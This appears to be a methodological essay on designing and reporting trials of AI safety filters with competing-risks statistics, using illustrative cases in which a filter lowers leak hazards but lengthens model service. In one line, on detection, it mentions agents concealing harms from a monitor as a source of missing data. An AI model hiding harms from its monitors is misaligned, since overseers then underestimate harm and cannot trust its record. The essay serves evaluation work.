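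If a change of model goes unnoticed, the estimated hazard mixes the hazards of both models. Suppose that, in Case C, the provider replaces the model at six months without changing its name. The new model has a monthly hazard of 0.01 with or without the filter, because the filter only blocks a kind of leak that the new model does not produce. Customers retire either model at the usual rate of 0.10. Estimated from first leaks per month at risk, the 12-month hazard ratio is 0.55. The provider would conclude that the filter prevents nearly half of leaks, but it prevents none from the model that customers now use.

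Random assignment would not reveal this error. Both groups change models on the same day, so the comparison between them remains fair, but the result is an average over two models. The problem is worse for an outsider who compares leaks before and after a provider introduces a filter, because a change of model at about the same time could explain the whole difference.

The same model name can also refer to different systems on the same day. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure cloud applies a content filter by default to OpenAI's models, while OpenAI's own service for developers does not. A customer who switches between them keeps the same model but gains or loses a safety measure.

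A safety measure can be a silent update. If the provider in Case A dropped the security certificate and ran the filter without telling anyone, it would be making the kind of change that Abraham and Bucknall want providers to log and report. Disclosure might restore some of the reassurance that kept customers on the old model. Whether that would raise their user-level risk depends on how safe the successor is.

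## How should a study of a safety measure be designed and reported?

A provider studying a filter must first choose whether to switch it on for some customers, for some employees of each customer, or for whole models. This choice determines whether retirement can differ between the groups, and therefore which effects the study can estimate.

### Customers, employees or models

In the filter trial, the provider assigns the filter to customers of one model. Customers in the two groups may leave at different times, but a shutdown ends all remaining deployments on the same day, so it acts as a fixed end of follow-up. Young and colleagues point out that reaching the end of a study isn't censoring if the study lasts at least as long as the horizon. A provider that plans to shut the model down after 16 months can therefore choose a horizon of 16 months or less. In Case A, such a trial would end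 before the risk curves cross at about 21 months.

Customers rarely all join on the same day. If some join ten months after the first, a shutdown in month 16 leaves only six months of follow-up for them, so it censors them in an estimate of 12-month risk. This is a minor problem if they resemble the customers who joined early, because an estimator described below can use the early customers' data for the missing six months.

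Bouke similarly requires that the end of follow-up for agent runs be part of the design and not depend on what happens in the run. A scheduled shutdown meets this requirement, but an emergency withdrawal after several leaks doesn't. The provider should also record when it announces the shutdown, because customers may start leaving that day, perhaps sooner in one group than in the other.

The provider should assign the filter to whoever decides when to retire the model. Suppose that in Case A it instead randomises employees within each company. Each company retires the model for all its employees at once, so employees with and without the filter lose the model on the same day. Assume that companies with half their staff on the filter have a monthly retirement hazard of 0.05, and that each employee's use of the model has the harm hazards of Case A. The 36-month risk per employee is then 42.7%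 without the filter and 26.3% with it, so the filter seems to lower the risk by 16.4 points. But giving it to everyone would raise the risk by 7.3 points, because companies would then keep the model much longer. Randomising employees is therefore a good way to test whether the blocking works, but it doesn't reliably predict what happens when the provider ships the filter.

Whole models are the hardest units to compare. Suppose a provider has six models and randomly picks three to get the filter. There are 20 ways to choose three models from six, so even if the filtered models have the three lowest leak rates, a filter with no effect would produce that result one time in 20. Thousands of customers per model help little, because they are all exposed to the same model's flaws. Providers also seldom assign filters at random. They often introduce a new filter together with a new model, and the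 comparison can't separate their effects. Customers also switch models. If a customer moves from an unfiltered model to a filtered one, an attack on code that the old model wrote may come after the move and be counted against the new model.

When customers have chosen whether to switch the filter on, without randomisation, Hernán and colleagues recommend writing the protocol of a randomised trial that would answer the question and imitating that trial with the existing records. They call this trial the target trial. Its protocol specifies who is eligible, which strategies the trial compares, how it assigns people to them, what the outcome is, when follow-up starts and ends, and which contrast the researchers want to estimate.

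Analysts can easily start follow-up too early, which can make a useless filter seem to reduce risk. Suppose some customers switch on such a filter after six months, and the analyst counts their follow-up from the first day. Their deployments have the same hazards as the unfiltered group, but their 12-month risk would appear to be 16.2% instead of 23.2%, because a deployment must go six months without a leak or retirement to join the filter group. A fair comparison starts at month 6 and includes only deployments still in the risk set that day.

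| Unit of assignment | Retirement in the two groups | What the study can estimate | What it can't estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of one model | Customers decide separately, but share a shutdown date | Total effects on harm and retirement up to the shutdown | Risks after the shutdown, or effects on other models |
| Employees within each customer | Identical | Effect on harm at the retirement rate of companies with a partial rollout | Effect of the measure on service life |
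| Whole models | Each model has its own dates | Difference between these particular models | How much of the difference comes from the measure |
| Customers who choose the measure themselves | Customers decide separately | Total effects, if the provider recorded what influenced both the choice and harm | Any effect, if unrecorded reasons for the choice also affect harm |

### What the provider has to record

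A filter can change how many leaks the provider notices as well as how many occur. Suppose the filter's logs help the provider detect 90% of first leaks in the filtered group, compared with 60% in the other group. In Case C, the true 12-month risks are 12.7% and 23.2%, but the provider would record only 11.4% and 13.9% if it never learned of the missed leaks and counted no later ones. The filter would seem to lower the risk by less than a fifth, when it actually lowers it by nearly half. The provider can prevent this by running the same detector in both groups, without alerting customers. Bouke likewise treats harms that an agent conceals from a monitor as missing data, which make the estimated hazard too low.

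For each deployment, the provider needs the date of assignment, the date and type of every harm, the date of retirement and the reason for it, and the date any logs stop. Near misses are also worth recording because they may explain both retirement and later harm.

Whether retirement is a competing event also depends on which records the study uses. Gran (2024), in *Causal inference with time-to-event outcomes under competing risk*, gives the example of hospital patients. Researchers who have only the hospital's records can count deaths during the stay, and discharge is a competing event because it rules out such a death. If they add data from national registries, they can also count deaths after discharge. Similarly, a provider can estimate user-level risk if it follows its customers after the old model is retired, but not from the old model's records alone.

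### Estimating the cumulative risk

If follow-up ends early for some deployments, simple proportions no longer give the cumulative risk. The provider needs an estimator that allows for censoring, and many analysts would use Kaplan–Meier.

If researchers treat retirement as censoring when they estimate cumulative risk, they get the net risk instead. In Case A without the filter, the net risk at 36 months is 76.3%, while the cumulative risk is 28.4%. The error is smaller with the filter because fewer deployments retire, so the filter seems to lower the risk when it actually raises it.

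The Aalen–Johansen estimator avoids this mistake. *Composite end points and competing risks analysis*, a review for medical researchers, describes the calculation in two steps. The analyst first calculates the share of people who have had no event of any kind, then the probability of the event of interest at each time. In symbols, if nᵢ deployments are in the risk set at time tᵢ and dᵢ of them have a first harm,

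risk by t = Σ S(just before tᵢ) × dᵢ/nᵢ

where the sum covers all times up to t, and S is the estimated share of deployments with neither a harm nor a retirement.

The table is a worked example with ten imaginary deployments. One customer joined late, so the data on that deployment stop after four months. The last three columns give the values after each event.

| Month | Event | In the risk set just before | Share with no event | Leak risk (Aalen–Johansen) | Leak risk (Kaplan–Meier) |
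|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retirement | 10 | 90.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Leak | 9 | 80.0% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| 3 | Retirement | 8 | 70.0% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| 4 | Data stop | 7 | 70.0% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | Leak | 6 | 58.3% | 21.7% | 25.9% |
| 7 | Retirement | 5 | 46.7% | 21.7% | 25.9% |
| 8 | Retirement | 4 | 35.0% | 21.7% | 25.9% |
| 9 | Leak | 3 | 23.3% | 33.3% | 50.6% |
| 12 | None | 2 | 23.3% | 33.3% | 50.6% |

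In month 5, for example, 70.0% of deployments have had no event and one of the six in the risk set leaks, so the risk rises by 70.0%/6, or 11.7 percentage points.

Each deployment starts with a tenth of the total. When the late joiner's data stop in month 4, the estimator divides its tenth equally among the six deployments that remain, so each now counts for 11.7%. This is reasonable because the late joiner could still have leaked. When a deployment retires, the Aalen–Johansen estimator keeps its share in the total and treats it as never leaking. Kaplan–Meier also divides a retired deployment's share among those that remain, so by month 9 the three remaining deployments count for 24.7% each.

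Dividing three leaks by ten deployments gives 30%, which is slightly too low because it assumes the late joiner would not have leaked by month 12.

### When the estimator needs weights

Dividing a lost deployment's share equally among the remaining deployments assumes that those deployments are representative of the lost one. This is plausible if the data stop because the customer joined late, but less plausible if they stop because the customer switched off its logs.

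Suppose half of 1,000 customers have sensitive data and a 12-month cumulative risk of a leak of 30%, and the other half have a risk of 4%. The overall risk is 17%. On the first day, half the customers with sensitive data switch off their logs. The provider then sees leaks at 75 of the remaining 250 customers with sensitive data and 20 of the 500 others, and would estimate a risk of 95/750, or 12.7%. If it knows which customers have sensitive data, it can count each of the 250 twice, which brings the estimate back to 17%. The near-miss example used the same inverse probability weights, but here they correct for lost logs. Retirement is still treated as a competing event.

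To estimate the total effect in a randomised trial, the provider needs weights only if the chance of losing a deployment's data is related to harm. Young and colleagues add that a deployment's weight stops changing once it retires, because nothing that happens to its logs afterwards can hide a leak. To estimate the controlled direct effect, the provider must also weight for retirement. If customers chose whether to use the filter, the provider needs another set of weights for that choice.

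Weighting requires a correct model of why data go missing or why customers retire. The g-formula requires correct models of the hazards and, if the analyst adjusts for characteristics that change over time, of how they change. Since the two methods can fail for different reasons, a large gap between their results is a warning that at least one of the models may be wrong. In the estrogen trial, the two methods' estimates were closer for the total effect than for the direct effect.

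### Harms that recur

The analyses so far follow each deployment only until its first harm. But a model can leak data several times, and a provider that has to notify customers or pay compensation needs to know how many leaks to expect. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* (Janvin, Young and colleagues, 2023) extends the total, controlled direct and separable effects to repeated events by replacing the risk of a first event with the expected number of events.

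Suppose a leak doesn't affect later leaks or retirement. The expected number of leaks per deployment by time t is the hazard of harm multiplied by the mean time in service:

expected leaks by t = λ × [1 − exp(−μt)]/μ

The table applies this formula to the three cases at 36 months, with the same illustrative hazards. The mean service times are longer than the mean times at risk of a first leak because a leak no longer ends follow-up.

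| | Mean months in service | Leaks per 1,000 deployments | Leaks per 100 months in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the measure | 9.7 | 389 | 4 |
| Case A: the measure prolongs service | 23.7 | 475 | 2 |
| Case B: the measure only hastens retirement | 3.3 | 133 | 4 |
| Case C: the measure leaves retirement alone | 9.7 | 195 | 2 |

In Case A, the filter halves the number of leaks per month in service but raises the total number by 22%. The total is lower with the filter until about month 24 and higher after that. Over the deployments' whole lifetime, the filter doubles the total from 400 to 800 leaks per 1,000 deployments, but raises the chance of at least one leak only from 28.6% to 44.4%. The count rises more because a long-lived deployment can leak repeatedly.

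Leaks per month in service corresponds to what trial statisticians call the "while alive" estimand, which divides the expected number of events by the mean time alive. This rate doesn't distinguish Case A from Case C, or Case B from having no filter. Janvin and colleagues object that such ratios make it harder to see how a treatment works and contain less information than separate curves for events and deaths. A provider that reports the rate should therefore also report the number of leaks and the mean time in service.

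Janvin and colleagues also distinguish this ratio of two averages from the average of each person's own ratio. Suppose one customer has one leak and leaves after a month, and another has one leak in 19 months. Together they have two leaks in 20 months, or 0.1 per month. The average of their individual rates is 0.53 per month, because the short deployment counts as much as the long one. The two measures differ most when leaks cause customers to leave.

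If leaks do drive customers away, preventing leaks is enough to prolong service. For example, if half of all leaks in Case C made the customer leave at once, the filter would lower the expected number of leaks from 329 to 178 per 1,000, a fall of 46% instead of 50%.

Janvin and colleagues estimated these effects for 2,623 patients over 75 in SPRINT, the trial of intensive blood pressure treatment. During the first 1,000 days, patients on intensive treatment had 66 recorded episodes of acute kidney injury and 52 deaths, compared with 44 episodes and 73 deaths on standard treatment. The estimated total effect of intensive treatment was 17 extra episodes per 1,000 patients (95% confidence interval −1 to 37), and the estimated controlled direct effect was also 17 (−3 to 37).

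Longer survival could account for some of the extra episodes, but probably only a few. The 21 additional survivors would have needed about one episode each to account for all 22 extra episodes, but intensive treatment averaged one episode per 20 patients. Chance remains a possible explanation, since both intervals include zero.

### Competing advice on what to report

Latouche, Allignol and colleagues (2013) give the most demanding advice, in *A competing risks analysis should report results on all cause-specific hazards*. They recommend reporting the cause-specific hazard ratios for all events, the subdistribution hazard ratios for the event of interest and the competing event, and plots of every cumulative risk. They also ask researchers to name each type of ratio, because many papers call both "HR", and to check whether each ratio is constant over time.

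Their example compares two ways of preparing leukaemia patients for a stem cell transplant. A gentler regimen was associated with a higher hazard of relapse than the standard one (cause-specific hazard ratio 1.56) but half the hazard of dying from the treatment (0.50). Both differences lead to more relapses, the second because patients who survive the treatment can still relapse. The subdistribution hazard ratio for relapse was therefore higher than the cause-specific one, at 1.83. The study wasn't randomised, so other differences between the patients may have contributed.

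Latouche and colleagues consider the results hardest to interpret when both cause-specific ratios are on the same side of 1. In case A, both are below 1, at 0.5 for harm and 0.25 for retirement. The lower harm hazard reduces the cumulative risk of harm and the lower retirement hazard increases it, so only the cumulative risks show which effect is larger. A single subdistribution hazard ratio would be of little use here because the true ratio changes so much over the 36 months.

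Young and colleagues disagree with the advice to report cause-specific hazard ratios when the question is what causes the event. They advise against routinely using any hazard to measure a causal effect, and recommend reporting the total effects on the event of interest and on the competing event. For a provider's main result, their advice is better, because leaks are what harm customers and the total effect measures the change in the risk of a leak. But a filter that blocks leaks and one that drives customers away can both lower the risk of a leak and raise the share of retirements, and then the two effects on risk can't distinguish them. Cases B and C both have this pattern at 36 months. The cause-specific hazards help to separate them, provided that retirement isn't selective.

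Nabi and colleagues offer the average cause-specific hazard as a compromise. Researchers often calculate a rate by dividing the number of events by the total time at risk. If the hazard changes over time, that rate depends on how long the researchers followed each person. Suppose deployments leak at a monthly hazard of 0.06 in their first three months and 0.02 afterwards, and retire at a monthly hazard of 0.10. Following the deployments for three months gives a leak rate of 0.06, but following them for 12 months gives 0.036. A filter that does nothing would appear to reduce the rate by 39% if the provider had 12 months of data on filtered deployments and three months on the others.

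The average cause-specific hazard avoids this problem by using the same horizon for both groups. Nabi and colleagues illustrate it with a trial of blood thinners in 671 cancer patients, in which the hazards of new clots and major bleeding both fell over six months. They calculate a separate rate for each outcome and treat only death as a competing event, so a patient who has bled still counts as at risk of a clot. A provider could do the same for leaks and flawed code. But in Case A the ratio of the average hazards is 0.5 at every horizon, so it can't replace the cumulative risks. Selective retirement also distorts this ratio.

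Drug regulators have their own vocabulary for these choices. In 2019 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for regulators and drug companies, issued E9(R1), an addendum on estimands. ICH training material defines intercurrent events as events after the start of treatment that affect the interpretation or existence of the measurements, such as stopping the drug or dying. Data lost because a patient leaves the study count as missing data instead. By analogy, a model's retirement is an intercurrent event, while a customer switching off the logs causes missing data. The text published by the FDA, the American drug regulator, says that the description of the estimand should reflect the study's question about intercurrent events and that the analysis should follow from the estimand.

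The guideline lists five strategies. The table applies them to retirement in Case A at 36 months.

| Strategy | Question about the filter | Result in Case A |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How does it change the risk of a leak, with retirement happening as it does? | +7.3 points |
| Composite variable | How does it change the risk of a leak or retirement? | −19.1 points |
| Hypothetical | How would it change the risk if nobody retired the model? | −25.0 points |
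| Principal stratum | How does it change the risk for deployments that would escape retirement with or without it? | Unknown |
| While on treatment | How does it change leaks during service? | Depends on the definition |

Hernán and colleagues argue that "while on treatment" specifies which data to use, not what the researchers want to estimate. The guideline's version for deaths is "while alive", which they interpret as the effect if deaths could be prevented, a controlled direct effect. The ratio that Janvin and colleagues discuss has the same name but doesn't require preventing any deaths. In Case A, the measure lowers the risk of a leak by 25.0 points under the first definition, and halves the number of leaks per month in service according to the ratio. If a provider named only the strategy, readers wouldn't know which result it meant.

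Hernán and colleagues object more broadly to the order of the steps in E9(R1), where researchers first list intercurrent events and then choose a strategy for each. They would start with the causal question, since whether an event competes with the outcome depends on what the outcome is. For example, retirement competes with a leak, but not with the composite outcome of a leak or retirement. EIWG's *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025), a list of queries from people applying the guideline, suggests the objection has some force. Six years after the addendum, it still asks for more guidance on which intercurrent events to identify, with death as an example.

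Regulators advise that a trial report give the number and timing of each intercurrent event in each group, according to ECA's *ICH E9 Addendum adopted*, a summary for the drug industry. The same practice would help almost any AI evaluation. If a provider published the dates of all retirements with and without the filter, readers could see at once that customers in Case A stay longer and customers in Case B leave sooner.

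### What hazards are still useful for

A provider that reports only risks still needs hazards to calculate those risks when some data are missing. Hazards also help it forecast risks for customers still using the model and estimate how the risk would change under a different retirement policy.

They also help in planning a trial. Suppose a provider expects a filter to halve the hazard of harm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference in 12-month risk at the usual 5% significance level. If the filter doesn't affect retirement, as in Case C, the standard formula for comparing two proportions gives about 205 deployments per group. If customers with the filter also stay longer, as in Case A, the risks are closer together and the trial needs about 1,170 per group. If harm in Case C were a tenth as common, the trial would need about 1,700 per group. A provider that planned only from the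 expected hazard ratio of 0.5 could easily run a trial that was much too small.

Changes also show up sooner in the hazard than in the cumulative risk. If attackers discover in month 20 a new way to extract data, the hazard jumps that month, while the cumulative risk changes only gradually because it includes all the earlier months. The provider should check whether the mix of customers has changed before attributing a jump to attackers.

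### Matching the contrast to the decision

The results for Case A range from a rise of 7.3 points to a fall of 25.0 points depending on the contrast, so a provider should choose its contrast before it sees the data. The table shows which contrast suits some common decisions, all at 36 months.

| Decision | Contrast | Result in Case A |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the filter and its certificate on this model | Total effect on harm, together with the effect on retirement | +7.3 points for harm, −26.4 for retirement |
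| Use the blocking without the certificate | Separable direct effect | −11.9 points |
| Extend the model's service | Effect of the filter at the planned retirement rate | −20.0 points at a monthly hazard of 0.025 |
| Release the model's weights | Controlled direct effect | −25.0 points |
| Protect users, whichever model they use | Difference in user-level risk | −8.0 points if λₛ is 0.02, −15.6 if it is 0.04 |
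| Budget for incidents | Difference in the expected number of harms | +86 leaks per 1,000 deployments |

A provider considering longer service also needs to know how many leaks the extra time will cause. If longer service lowers the retirement hazard as much as the certificate does in Case A, it will add 19.2 points to the 36-month risk with the filter on.

The figure for releasing weights applies only if the safety measure stays with the model. A filter on the provider's servers isn't released with the weights, and users may remove a filter that is. A measure added through further training is harder to remove by accident, but users can still retrain the model.

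### A model report for Case A

Suppose the provider assigned 10,000 deployments to each group and observed exactly the numbers expected under the illustrative hazards. It could report the trial as follows.

> The provider randomly assigned 20,000 customers of one model to receive both a filter and a security certificate, or neither. It followed each deployment until its first leak, its retirement or month 36, and lost no logs. The main question was how giving both to every customer would change the share of deployments with a leak within 36 months, if customers retired the model when they normally would.

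> | | Without the filter | With the filter | Contrast (95% confidence interval) |
> |---|---|---|---|
> | First leak within 12 months | 23.2% | 18.5% | −4.7 points (−5.8 to −3.6) |
> | First leak within 36 months | 28.4% | 35.6% | +7.3 points (6.0 to 8.5) |
> | Retired without a leak within 36 months | 71.0% | 44.6% | −26.4 points (−27.7 to −25.1) |
> | Mean time at risk over 36 months | 7.1 months | 17.8 months | +10.7 months |
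> | First leaks per month at risk | 0.040 | 0.020 | Ratio 0.50 (0.48 to 0.53) |

> The filter lowered the risk of a leak in the first year but raised it over three years. Filtered deployments leaked half as often per month at risk, but customers kept them in service much longer. If nobody had retired the model, an estimated 76.3% of deployments would have leaked within three years without the filter, and 51.3% with it. These estimates assume that the retired deployments would have leaked at the same rate as those that stayed in service, which the trial can't confirm. The provider didn't follow customers to their next models, so it doesn't know whether the filter lowered their overall risk. It also didn't test the filter without the certificate.
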